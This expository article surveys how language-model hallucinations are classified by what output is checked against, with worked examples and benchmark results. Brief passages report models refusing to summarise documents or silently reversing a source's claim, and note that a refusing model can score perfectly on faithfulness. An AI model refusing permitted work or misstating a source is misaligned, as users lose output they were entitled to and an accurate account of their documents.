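# Types of hallucination in language models, classified by what the output is checked against

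## What counts as a hallucination, and the five things output can be checked against

A hallucination is fluent, confident output from a language model that is wrong or unsupported, such as a citation to a paper that does not exist or a summary containing a detail that the article never gave. Researchers agree about many such cases but much less about the definition, in good part because they compare the output with different things. For example, a date can match a document that the user pasted in and still be false, or contradict the document and be true. Published classification schemes differ mainly in which comparisons they count and in whether a statement fails only when something contradicts it or also when nothing supports it.

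### How fluent text comes to be wrong

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts the next word across a huge body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make the right word more likely. To answer a user, the model takes in the user's text (the prompt) and computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. A sampling step picks one and appends it, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes two further stages that turn this text-completer into an assistant. In one, the model learns from examples of instructions with good responses. In the other, it learns to produce responses that score well with another model trained to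 predict people's preferences.

The information in an answer therefore comes from the prompt or from the parameters the model learned in training. This is also true of a model with a search tool, because the search results go into the prompt. The basic procedure never compares a sentence with the world before producing it.

Pretraining text carries no labels for true and false, so a model learns what sentences look like from fluent examples alone, as OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains. Large models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns that birthdays lack. For the research paper behind that article, also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 in May 2025 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but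 his birthday is in autumn.

The paper backs this up with a theorem. Take a pile of texts, half of them valid and half of them errors picked at random, and set a classifier to sort one from the other. Any language model can double as that classifier: count a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above one divided by the number of possible errors. Then

model's error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − (number of valid texts ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

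where δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, and should be small after pretraining. For birthdays the middle term nearly vanishes, since every person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. So if a model cannot tell true birthdays from false ones, it will write false ones. The proof assumes training text without a single error in it, which means that cleaning the data would not make the problem go away. A companion result puts a rough number on it: if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

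Kalai and colleagues think models so often guess instead of writing "I don't know" because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a blank, so a guess can only help. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that its older model o4-mini abstained on 1% of questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. Ranking the two by accuracy would put the older model first, even though it gave far more wrong answers.

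Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku has a circuit, on by default, that leads to a "not enough information" response, and that a feature for familiar names switches it off. When a name is familiar but nothing else about the person is, the feature can still switch the circuit off, and the model then produces a plausible but invented answer. When the researchers switched the circuit off themselves, the model answered that an unknown "Michael Batkin" plays chess. This is one mechanism in one model, and the researchers say that their method captures only a fraction of the computation.

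### How the word widened

Most of this concerns facts a model has to recall. Language researchers first used the word "hallucination" for a different failure, in which the model already had the material in its input.

"Hallucination" first had a positive sense. In computer vision around 2000, it meant adding plausible pixels to sharpen a blurry image, according to *AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024). Research on machine translation gave the word its negative sense. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) used it for translations "completely untethered from the source material", whether or not they were true of the world.

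Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) set a stricter test for summarisation in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, where a summary contains a hallucination if any part of it lacks support in the input document. They took 500 BBC articles, each with four machine-written summaries and one by a journalist, and had three annotators mark every summary. More than 70% of single-sentence summaries contained hallucinations. Under this definition, some hallucinations are true. One system correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, though the article never mentioned the year. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept additions like this, but over 90% of the material that systems added from outside the article was wrong.

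Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, gave the field its standard definition of hallucination: content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". They call agreement with the source faithfulness, and agreement with facts about the world factuality. But the meaning of "source" changes with the task. In summarisation it is the document, in dialogue it can be the conversation so far or some external text, and in question answering it is world knowledge, so an unfaithful answer is a false one. Ji and colleagues also count it as hallucination when a model reproduces a real person's email address from its training text, because the address was not in the source, even though it may be accurate.

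General chatbots came next, and their users often supply no document. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, say that the definition "appears to have considerably expanded" with the versatility of the models. OpenAI now defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models", a definition that does not mention a source. Kalai and colleagues mention a common competing definition, output that is not grounded in the training data or the prompt. Maleki and colleagues searched fourteen databases up to October 2023 and collected 333 records that define the term. They found no consistent definition, and hardly any definitions from outside computer science before ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Brunello (2026), in *Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, thinks that what counts as a hallucination now depends partly on the individual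 user. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, describe the term's continued expansion to software agents, where an action that does not fit the agent's instructions or surroundings can count as a hallucination.

Some psychiatrists dislike the word "hallucination" because a program has no senses to deceive it and because the metaphor stigmatises people with mental illness. These complaints are reasonable, but a new word would not settle what the output should be checked against. At least one of the papers that Maleki and colleagues list as preferring "confabulation" does not define the term.

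### Claim, reference and result

Any test for hallucination compares a claim, meaning one checkable statement in the output, with a reference. The result is that the reference supports the claim if it implies that the claim is true, contradicts it if it implies that the claim is false, and otherwise leaves it unsupported. A reference can support a claim without using the same words. Maynez and colleagues, for instance, don't count paraphrases, or anything a reader can infer from the document, as hallucinations.

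Splitting output into claims takes some judgement. A single sentence may contain several claims, which may get different results when checked. Each claim must also keep its hedges. Liu and colleagues warn against treating "X is likely true" as if it were "X is true".

Most of the disagreement, though, is over unsupported claims. Liu and colleagues, who define hallucination against an explicitly stated reference, count only false claims as hallucinations, not unknown ones. Zhang and colleagues treat everything unverifiable as a failure because they want a clear rule, but they concede that this includes harmless things such as an idea for a research paper.

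An example shows how much depends on the choice of reference. A user gives a model a short note that puts the completion of the Eiffel Tower in 1899. The note is wrong; the true year is 1889. The user asks, using the note, for the year of completion and for the tower's age in 2000. Five possible outputs:

- A: "1889."
- B: "1899."
- C: "1899, so it was 111 years old in 2000."
- D: a longer answer that gives 1899 at first and 1889 later on.
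- E: "1899, and 61 men first painted it." The note contains nothing about painters.

A tester can check output against five references. The prompt includes the note and the user's instruction. The model's other output is whatever else it has written in the same answer or conversation. Logic, which here includes arithmetic, determines whether one claim follows from another. The training data are the texts the model learned from, and established facts are what reliable records show about the world. Suppose that this model's training data always give 1889, and that neither they nor any reliable record gives the number of painters.

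| Output | Prompt | Own other output | Logic | Training data | Established facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | contradicted | nothing to compare | no step to check | supported | supported |
| B | supported | nothing to compare | no step to check | contradicted | contradicted |
| C | year supported, age contradicted | contradicted | step fails | year contradicted, age supported | year contradicted, age supported |
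| D | 1899 supported, 1889 contradicted | contradicted | no step to check | 1899 contradicted, 1889 supported | 1899 contradicted, 1889 supported |
| E | year supported, painters unsupported | no conflict | no step to check | year contradicted, painters unsupported | year contradicted, painters unsupported |

A and B get opposite results, and a person who wants the model to stick to the note will prefer B, even though a fact-checker would reject it. B's failure also depends on how the tester words the claim. Because the user asked for an answer from the note, a charitable reader could take B to mean "The note gives 1899", which is true, and B would then pass every check.

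The arithmetic in C is wrong, because subtracting 1899 from 2000 gives 101, not 111. But 111 is the tower's real age in 2000, counting from 1889, so a fact-checker who looked up only the age would find no error. C also fails against its own earlier output, because its two halves conflict, though a reader has to do the subtraction to see it. D gives two years that cannot both be right. A reader can see this without subtracting or knowing anything about the tower, but needs another reference to find out which year is wrong.

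With E everything hangs on the treatment of unsupported claims. Nothing contradicts the 61 painters, and nothing backs them up. (Strictly, E's own first claim does not support them either, but nobody expects each statement in an answer to follow from the one before. Against a model's own output, only contradiction is a sensible test.)

A, B, D and E also leave out the tower's age. A missing answer is not a claim, so it gets no result. Zhang and colleagues list incompleteness as a separate problem from hallucination.

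In the table, the training data and the established facts always agree, but only because of what we assumed this model learned. They disagree when a fact changes after the training cut-off, the date a model's training data end. *HalluLens*, a hallucination benchmark (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a model with a September 2023 cut-off that names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. That answer matches the model's training data but has been false since the Paris games of 2024.

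### Four schemes and their references

The best-known schemes each use only some of these references, and their terms overlap confusingly. Bang and colleagues keep Ji and colleagues' terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but define them against different references. Zhang and colleagues (2023) use "context" to mean the model's earlier output, while Huang and colleagues use it to mean the supplied text (the documents or data that the user puts in the prompt).

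| Scheme | Categories | Reference for each, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | intrinsic; extrinsic | the source, for both; what counts as the source varies with the task |
| Zhang and colleagues | input-conflicting; context-conflicting; fact-conflicting | the prompt; the model's earlier output; established facts |
| Huang and colleagues | factuality; faithfulness | established facts; the prompt together with the output's own consistency and logic |
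| Bang and colleagues | extrinsic; intrinsic | the training data; the prompt |

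## Checking output against the prompt

A prompt has two parts, the supplied text and the instruction. Early research compared output only with the text, because a summary or a translation has an obvious original to check it against.

Ji and colleagues call output that contradicts the source an intrinsic hallucination, and output that the source neither supports nor contradicts an extrinsic hallucination. In their example, a news article reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary that puts the approval in 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. The article also mentions that clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have begun, but doesn't say where. If the summary adds that China has started such trials, that is an extrinsic hallucination, and a reader can't tell from the article whether it is true.

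Ji and colleagues accept that a true addition can make a summary more informative, but they report that most researchers are wary of additions because they cannot be checked against the source. Tolerance for additions is very low in summarisation and higher in open-ended dialogue, where a system should be engaging as well as faithful.

Ji and colleagues took the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" from earlier work, including that of Maynez and colleagues, who defined them differently. For Maynez and colleagues, an intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the document, and an extrinsic one adds material from outside it. Suppose an article mentions Barack Obama and the office of President of the United States but never says that Obama holds the office. If a summary of the article says "President Obama", that is an intrinsic hallucination under Maynez and colleagues' definition, because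 both parts of the phrase come from the article. Under Ji and colleagues' definition it is extrinsic, because the article neither states nor contradicts it. Huang and colleagues limit "extrinsic" to what neither the source nor an outside knowledge base can verify, and under their wording "President Obama" is neither kind of hallucination. A count of extrinsic hallucinations is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition the annotators used.

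### How often each kind occurs

In 2020, Maynez and colleagues tested summarization systems that are now outdated. Between 17% and 20% of each system's summaries contained an intrinsic hallucination, as they defined the term, and between 63% and 72% contained an extrinsic one. They counted a summary only if all three annotators had marked at least one of the same words. The journalists' own summaries had the lowest rate of intrinsic hallucination, at 7.4%, and the highest rate of extrinsic hallucination, at 73.1%.

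This odd result comes from the dataset. Each "summary" was the opening sentence of a BBC article, and the rest of the article does not always repeat what the opening says. A model trained on such pairs learns to add information that is not in the text it summarizes. Maynez and colleagues presumed that the journalists added things they knew, though they did not check the journalists' sentences for truth. But even in the best system, only 6.6% of the extrinsic hallucinations were true.

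Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, viewed additions more favorably. One article in the same BBC dataset referred only to "Mr Juncker", and the summary called him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. The article contained neither the title nor the first name, but both were correct and would help a reader. Cao and colleagues checked all 2,838 names, dates and numbers in 800 summaries by the model BART. The article supported 67.7% of these. Another 15.5% were unsupported but true, 14.8% were unsupported and not shown to be true, and 1.9% misused something from the article.

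About half of BART's additions were true, against 6.6% in the earlier study. The better model may explain part of the gap, but the two teams also counted differently. Maynez and colleagues' annotators judged whole summaries, and counted a summary as false if it contained even one false detail. Cao and colleagues judged each name separately, so "Jean-Claude" counts as a true addition even if the rest of the sentence is false. They also labelled a name "non-factual" when they could find nothing online to confirm or refute it, so their 14.8% includes unverified additions as well as false ones.

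The researchers' attempt to automate the two checks shows how different they are. Their detector compares how probable a name is given only the rest of the summary with how probable it is once a model has also seen the article, on the assumption that the article should do little to raise the probability of a wrong name. Simply searching the article for a name was almost as good at finding unsupported names. The search classified 92.9% of names correctly and the detector 93.1%. (The researchers had already removed names that occur in the article in a different role, which a search would miss.) Separating true names from false ones was harder, with the search getting 81.3% right and the detector 91.0%.

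*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of benchmarks from Google, includes a larger test of more recent models. The 15 models received documents of up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), each with a request and an instruction to answer from the document alone. An answer passes only if every claim in it is supported by the prompt or needs no support. Pass rates ran from 29.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 74.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some newer models scored lower than their predecessors. Gemini 3 Pro passed 69.0% of the time, and GPT-5.1 passed 50.0%, compared with 69.6% for GPT-5.

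These numbers are rough because long answers give a model many chances to fail and the judges are language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. On 320 answers that people had also rated, the two judges agreed with the people 76% and 72% of the time. People had passed about 79% of those answers, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed with them more often but caught no failures.

The pass rates do not separate contradictions from additions, but *Faithful by Design* (2026), a small study of clinical trial summaries, gives some idea of how the two compare. One annotator scored 51 pairs of outputs by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The models averaged 2.73 for reporting statistics correctly and only 1.55 for avoiding unsupported claims, their lowest score. Scores from one annotator are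 weak evidence, but they fit what Maynez and colleagues found six years earlier, that models add to a source more often than they misstate it.

A model can also depart from a source because the source is wrong. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for one claim, presented as the conclusion of a large study. The claim agreed with what models believe in only one document of each pair. Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarized those documents faithfully 99.0% of the time and the others 66.7% of the time. Every model tested showed a gap of at least 3.8 percentage points. A model could have flagged the error in a separate, explicit disclaimer and its summary would still have counted as faithful.

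The models varied in what they did instead. On safety-related documents, Claude refused to write the summary 46.6% of the time and silently reversed the claim 1.3% of the time. One version of the open model Tulu 3 silently reversed the claim in 46.9% of cases. These reversals resemble answering "1889" to a user whose note gives 1899 for the Eiffel Tower. The output is true but gives the user a mistaken idea of what the document contains. Zahraei and colleagues do not call this hallucination, a term they reserve for fabricating content absent from the document. By Ji and colleagues' definition, however, a reversed claim is a clear intrinsic hallucination. Zahraei and colleagues also count refusals as unfaithful, but a refusal makes no claim about the subject, so it fits neither of Ji and colleagues' categories.

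### Output that leaves things out

Refusal is an extreme case of output that conveys less than it should, which is a common fault. In *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, Van Deemter (2024) uses logic to analyze this fault together with hallucination. The paper considers data-to-text generation, in which a program turns structured data into sentences and has to express all of it. The output can therefore be checked for whether the input implies it and whether it implies the input.

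An input might say that a place x is a restaurant, that its food is Italian and that its prices are low. The sentence "x is an affordable Italian restaurant" matches this input perfectly, because the input and the sentence imply each other. The table shows how van Deemter assesses this sentence and four worse ones, next to the labels from Ji and colleagues and from Dušek and Kasner's *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* (2020).

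| Output | Input implies output? | Output implies input? | van Deemter | Ji and colleagues | Dušek and Kasner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "x is an affordable Italian restaurant" | yes | yes | well matched | no fault | no fault |
| "x is an Italian restaurant" | yes | no | too weak | no category | omission |
| "x is an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" | no | yes | too strong | extrinsic | hallucination |
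| "x is a veggie restaurant" | no | no | independent | extrinsic | hallucination and omission |
| "x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant" | no; it implies the opposite | no | contradictory | intrinsic | hallucination and omission |

The same categories apply to numbers. If the input gives the temperature as above 22 °C, then "above 21" is too weak, "above 23" is too strong, "below 25" is independent (24 fits both statements, but 30 fits only the input), and "below 22" is contradictory. A tautology such as "x is Italian or not" is too weak because it is true of everything. A self-contradiction such as "x is a veggie steak restaurant" counts as too strong because in classical logic it implies everything, including the input.

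Both older schemes merge cases that van Deemter thinks carry different risks. Ji and colleagues give "affordable veggie Italian restaurant" and "veggie restaurant" the same label, though one keeps everything in the input and the other loses most of it. Dušek and Kasner give "veggie restaurant" and "affordable Norwegian restaurant" the same label, though only the Norwegian one contradicts the data. (Even that takes an assumption, namely that a restaurant with Italian food isn't also Norwegian.)

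Dušek and Kasner's method merges contradicted and unsupported claims as a by-product. They used a model trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Their program turns each fact in the data into a simple sentence. It reports an omission if the output fails to imply one of these sentences, and a hallucination if the sentences taken together fail to imply the output. In their example, the data describe Blue Spice as a pub in the riverside area, and the output is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." The program reports an omission (the pub) and a hallucination (the kids). The inference model rated contradiction as the most likely relation in both directions, with probabilities of 0.87 and 0.72, perhaps because it had learned that pubs are unsuitable for children. But the program checks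 only whether implication is the most likely relation, so it doesn't record the contradiction.

The mergers matter less if the tester splits the output into single claims. "x is an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" and "x is a veggie restaurant" share one unsupported claim, that the restaurant is vegetarian, and differ only in what they leave out. A tester who labels each claim and keeps a separate list of missing facts can therefore identify all four of van Deemter's faults. The tester can also see from the list that "x is a Norwegian restaurant" is worse than "x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant", since it also omits the price. Van Deemter concedes that the whole-sentence analysis cannot show this difference.

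Hardly anyone keeps such a list. Most tests for hallucination check only the claims in the output, so they miss omitted facts. For many tasks this is deliberate, because a good summary leaves out most of the document. Dušek and Kasner say in a footnote that their two-way check suits only tasks where the output must express every input fact. Where the program selects its content, they would check only for hallucination, or compare the output with the selected facts if the selection has been recorded. Omission therefore appears as a category mainly in work on data-to-text generation. In *Have Your Text and Use It Too!*, for instance, Harkous, Groves and Saffari (2020) trained a classifier with separate classes for omission, repetition, hallucination and wrong values. They created training examples of omission by deleting a sentence from a correct text, and of hallucination by inserting a sentence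 from another text.

If a faithfulness score ignores omissions, a model can score well without giving useful answers. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) points out that a model that refuses every question would score 100% on faithfulness. ChatGPT-5-mini showed a similar pattern when prompts warned it against making things up. Its faithfulness scores were highest in the same conditions where it failed to extract the answers.

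Cheng and colleagues guard against this problem by having their judge models also check whether an answer properly addresses the request. An answer that doesn't counts as a failure, even if all of it has support. In one example, a user asked for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy from a detailed report, and the answer was that wind energy is good because it is renewable and clean but has some challenges too. This second test catches some omissions, but only those that make an answer nearly worthless. An answer with five of the report's six disadvantages would presumably pass, and a weather summary that left out only the hurricane might too.

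### What the instruction does

How much an answer may leave out depends on what the user asked for, which is a matter for the instruction and not the supplied text. Zhang and colleagues recognise that a user's input has these two parts but call a departure from either one an input-conflicting hallucination. Their main example concerns the text: a user asks for a summary of a paragraph about "my friend Hill", and the summary is about Lucas. Huang and colleagues use two categories. Context inconsistency is a departure from the supplied text, as when a passage puts the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa and the summary puts it in mountain ranges. Instruction inconsistency is an unintended departure from what the user asked for. (A model that declines a harmful request on purpose is not guilty of it.)

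In their example of instruction inconsistency, a user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model replies that the capital of France is Paris. It is hard to see what is hallucinated here. The reply's only claim is true, and nothing in the prompt contradicts it. The question doesn't name a capital, and the instruction to translate it is neither true nor false and implies nothing about France.

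The original reply is better described as a failure to follow instructions. It is false only if read as a tacit claim to be the Spanish translation, and by that reasoning a model that writes four bullet points for a user who wanted three has also hallucinated. The word would then cover every failure to follow instructions. If the model had said it would answer the question instead of translating it, and then given Paris, nothing in the reply would be false, even tacitly, but the user would still have no translation. If it had offered "¿Cuál es la capital de Italia?" as the translation, it would have attempted the task and misrepresented the supplied sentence. Only this last version resembles the Ebola and Nile errors. Huang and colleagues' separate category is useful because it allows cases like the original reply to be left out of the count.

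The instruction matters when interpreting the results of the check, because it determines whether an unsupported addition is a fault. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five collections of documents. The prompt forbade outside information for four collections, but for the fifth, SciNews, it invited accessible explanations of technical terms. When the researchers checked claims against the source alone, the human summaries scored below the models' average only on SciNews. Those scores recovered when the researchers checked claims against outside knowledge.

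Their explanation is that people tend to add background on purpose, whereas models more often make things up, so a source-only check penalises people more. A source-only check is right for the four collections where the prompt banned additions, because even a true addition breaks the rule. On SciNews, it penalises writers for doing what the task called for. Cao and colleagues' defence of "European Commission President" needs the same qualification, because the addition is good for a newspaper reader but bad for a user who wants to know exactly what the article contains.

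### When the source is silent

Zhang and colleagues' formal definition of "input-conflicting" hallucination requires only that content "deviates from" the input, which is broader than the name suggests. They gave Llama 3.1 70B several paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asked which temple his mentor returned to in Japan. The model named Eihei-ji. They call this a clear case of input-conflicting hallucination, although by their own account the paragraphs never mention that detail and nothing in them contradicts it. The category therefore includes both of Ji and colleagues' kinds, as well as disobeyed instructions.

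The name can be defended if an answer to a question about a supplied text can be read as a claim about what the text says. On that reading, the answer "Eihei-ji" means that the text gives Eihei-ji, which is false. The summary that mentions Lucas has to be read the same way. A paragraph about Hill implies nothing about whether somebody called Lucas loves basketball, so the summary is wrong only as a report of what the paragraph contains. This reading also explains why Ji and colleagues label the output "Jerry didn't go to the bookstore" intrinsic when the source is a Chinese sentence that means "Michael went to the bookstore on Thursday". Michael's trip is no evidence about Jerry, but the output is false as a report of the Chinese sentence.

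But applying this reading everywhere would eliminate the extrinsic category. If every claim is about what the text contains, then a claim that isn't in the text is false, not merely unsupported. The invented vaccine trials in China become the same kind of error as the wrong date for the Ebola vaccine. Ji and colleagues seem to use one reading for Jerry and the other for China. Annotators need to know which to use, and the instruction is again the best guide. If the instruction is "What does this document say about the trials?", the claim about China is a false report. In a general article about vaccines that draws on the document, it is an unsupported claim about the world.

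### Likely inferences, vague words and metaphors

Even when the reading is settled, it is not always clear what a source implies. Huang and colleagues describe a news item about a Dr. Kim who has published a paper on quantum computing, and a summary that refers to "Dr. Kim from South Korea". The model has guessed a nationality from a surname. The guess may well be right, but the article doesn't support it. Most people would call this a hallucination, as Huang and colleagues do. Yet Maynez and colleagues allow a summary to contain anything a reader can infer from the document, and readers often make inferences they aren't certain of.

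Van Deemter met the problem in a pilot study in which experts applied the logical analysis to advertisements. Some of the texts contained information that was not in the input but could be inferred from it with high probability, and van Deemter leaves open whether these are hallucinations. *Averaging Bias* (2026), a study of how people rate faithfulness, uses a strict rule in its prompt for a model that judges summaries. The model should accept a sentence only if the source directly supports or "trivially" entails every claim in it, and reject the sentence when in doubt. This rule gives more consistent answers about Dr. Kim, but it could also reject "President Obama" and many other inferences that no reader would object to. Borderline cases also remain, because the model still has to decide which claims are "trivially" entailed.

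Vague words cause a similar difficulty. Van Deemter asks whether a temperature above 22 °C in the data implies a warm day. The answer depends on the reader, the season and the country. Dušek and Kasner found real cases when they tested their program on restaurant descriptions. It flagged "cheap" as an error where the data gave a price range of less than £20, and "adult-only" where the data marked a place as not family-friendly. Many people would accept "cheap", but "adult-only" is more doubtful, since a restaurant can be a poor choice for families without turning children away. Even van Deemter's perfect match depends on a judgement like this, because it treats "affordable" as equivalent to a low price.

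Metaphors need to be handled differently. A forecast of "wall-to-wall sunshine" on a sunny day is accurate, but a program that interprets it literally will find no walls in the data and class the sentence as independent of its input. Van Deemter proposes working out pronouns, irony and implied meanings first, then checking what the sentence conveys in context. The principle is surely right, but applying it takes much more than deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and van Deemter doubted that the inference models of 2023 could handle even vague and ambiguous wording.

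For advertisements, van Deemter's annotators also had to judge remarks like "This place has an amazing atmosphere", which nothing in the input implies. They were to let it pass because an unhappy customer would have trouble proving it false in court. Van Deemter admits that this changes the question from whether the input supports the claim to whether the claim is true in the world.

### Text with no source

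Some prompts contain only an instruction, such as a request for an essay on tax policy. They give no facts for the essay to repeat, distort or omit, so the essay can be checked only for whether it follows the instruction. It might be about housing instead, or run to ten pages when the user wanted two, but these departures are not false claims.

Van Deemter considers counting everything that shaped the answer, including the training data, as the input. Van Deemter notes that this input would usually contradict itself because its documents disagree. In classical logic, a contradictory input implies every output, so no essay could fail the check. Avoiding this requires a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply everything, but then it is much less clear what "follows from the input" means.

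Van Deemter proposes asking whether the essay is true, instead of whether the input implies it, and whether the essay is informative enough for its purpose, instead of whether it implies the input. Neither question is easy to answer for a political essay, because people disagree about the facts and about which of them matter. A tester can still check whether the essay contradicts itself without settling those disagreements.

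## Checking output against the model's own other output

A tester can compare a model's output with its other output by checking an essay it wrote for contradictions, or by asking it the same question again to see whether the answer changes. Neither method needs a source document or a reliable record of the facts, so testers can use them when the other checks are impossible.

### Contradictions in one answer or conversation

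Zhang and colleagues use the term context-conflicting hallucination for output that conflicts with something the model wrote earlier. In their example, a user asks about the commissioner of the NBA. The answer starts with Adam Silver, the commissioner, and mentions his concern for players' health, but ends with a complaint that "Stern's words and actions" clash with his stated goal of caring for players. Stern is a former commissioner. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models make such errors when they lose track of earlier text or fail to identify the relevant part.

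Even this example takes some interpretation. Silver and Stern are different men, so a claim about one can't strictly contradict a claim about the other. Readers see a conflict because they assume the whole answer is about one commissioner, and because the only "stated goal" it mentions is Silver's.

The instructions in *RankJudge* (2026), a program that writes test conversations with planted faults, suggest planting a self-contradiction by changing "primary factor" to "one of several factors" in a later turn. But a primary factor usually is one of several, so both statements can be true, though the later one leaves a different impression, which may well matter to the user.

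Few researchers define hallucination mainly as self-contradiction. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) sorted 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, drawn from five major conferences. Only 4% defined it as inconsistency within a single response.

In *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure self-contradiction. They had four models write encyclopedia-style descriptions of 30 subjects. For each sentence, they gave the same model the preceding text and the sentence with its key fact missing, then had it fill in the blank. One description of the computer scientist William T. Freeman said he was born on 15 August 1955. When given only "He" and "was born" from that sentence, ChatGPT filled in 1960. This method produced at least one contradiction for 15.7% of GPT-4's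 sentences, 17.7% of ChatGPT's, 19.0% of Llama 2 70B's and 22.9% of Vicuna-13B's.

The figures come from old models, and they don't measure how often text that a user would read contradicts itself, because the model wrote the second sentence only for the test, to fill the same position as the first. Mündler and colleagues left contradictions between different parts of a text for future work.

In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for contradictions within finished texts. They gave 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words to models from 2025 and earlier, then used OpenAI's o4-mini to search the stories for conflicting passages. It found 0.113 errors per 10,000 words in GPT-5's stories, 0.305 in Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 0.520 in Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The worst system, a 13-billion-parameter model adapted for long texts, had 3.664. That is about 0.09 errors per story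 for GPT-5 and 0.37 for Claude.

The figures are rough. Li and colleagues tested the checker on 200 stories containing 1,000 planted errors. It found 550 of them, while two professional web novelists found 171. It also flagged roughly 70 supposed errors that nobody had planted, or about one for every three stories. It flagged errors in Claude's stories at a similar rate. Some of the 70 unplanted errors may be real mistakes by the model that wrote the test stories.

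Not all the errors are self-contradictions. In one story set in Victorian London, Lady Emily takes out an iPhone. A reader needs to know something about the history of telephones to notice the error, so catching it partly involves checking the story against established facts. The researchers' list of error types also includes abandoned plot elements, which are omissions.

A fact and the passage that contradicts it are often far apart. For contradictions about dates and times, the average gap was 29.7% of the story, or about 2,700 words in a story of 9,000. Longer stories contained more errors, but *ConWriter* (2026), a study of story generation, warns that the error rate per word does not necessarily rise with length, because a long story can contain a few errors and still be mostly coherent.

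Distance also matters in conversations, where a checker that reads one turn at a time misses conflicts with earlier turns. *VISTA* (2025), which checks dialogues claim by claim, detected contradictions much better when it included the dialogue so far. With GPT-5 as the checker, this raised its F1 score, which combines the share of contradictions found with the share of flags that are right, by 61.2 points.

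### What a contradiction reveals

When a model contradicts itself, as with the dates 1899 and 1889 for the Eiffel Tower, at least one of its statements is false, but the contradiction doesn't show which. Finding a contradiction takes no outside knowledge, so this check can catch errors that fact-checking misses. Mündler and colleagues could neither confirm nor refute 35.2% of ChatGPT's self-contradictions using text they found online, but each one still showed that at least one statement was false.

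Two contradictory statements may both be false. Freeman was born in 1957, according to the Wikipedia page the researchers consulted, so 1955 and 1960 are both wrong. Both statements were false in 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions, so keeping one of the two would usually have left an error in the text.

For this reason, Mündler and colleagues had a model delete the disputed detail instead of choosing between versions. The sentence about Freeman became "William T. Freeman was born in the United States." The method removed up to 89.5% of the models' contradictions, but it can also remove true statements. For example, ChatGPT described the PlayStation 4 once as the eighth generation of PlayStation consoles and once, correctly, as the fourth. The repaired sentence leaves out the generation and gives only the release year.

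Li and colleagues do choose, by treating the earlier passage as the truth. This makes sense for fiction, where usually no outside fact can settle a character's age and readers rely on what the story has already established. Even in fiction, though, their checker can't tell a mistake from a deliberate surprise ending. In a factual answer, coming first doesn't make a statement more likely to be right, and in the Eiffel Tower answer the earlier statement is the wrong one.

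An answer can also be consistent because it repeats the same mistake. Each new word depends on the text so far, so a false date in the first paragraph makes later paragraphs more likely to fit that date. *IUQ* (2026), a study of uncertainty in long answers, reports that models make up facts to keep a text logically consistent. Its method turns each claim into a short question, which the model answers without seeing the surrounding text. These answers might contradict a biography that is coherent on its own.

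### Corrections and capitulations

A reasonable rule is to count an unacknowledged change as a contradiction, but not an explicit correction. Suppose the Eiffel Tower answer had read: "The tower was completed in 1899. Correction: it was completed in 1889." Zhang and colleagues' definition covers any content that conflicts with earlier output, so on a literal reading the correction is a hallucination. That seems wrong, because the answer withdraws the first date, and a test that penalised the correction would score a model higher for leaving 1899 uncorrected. The first date is still a factual error.

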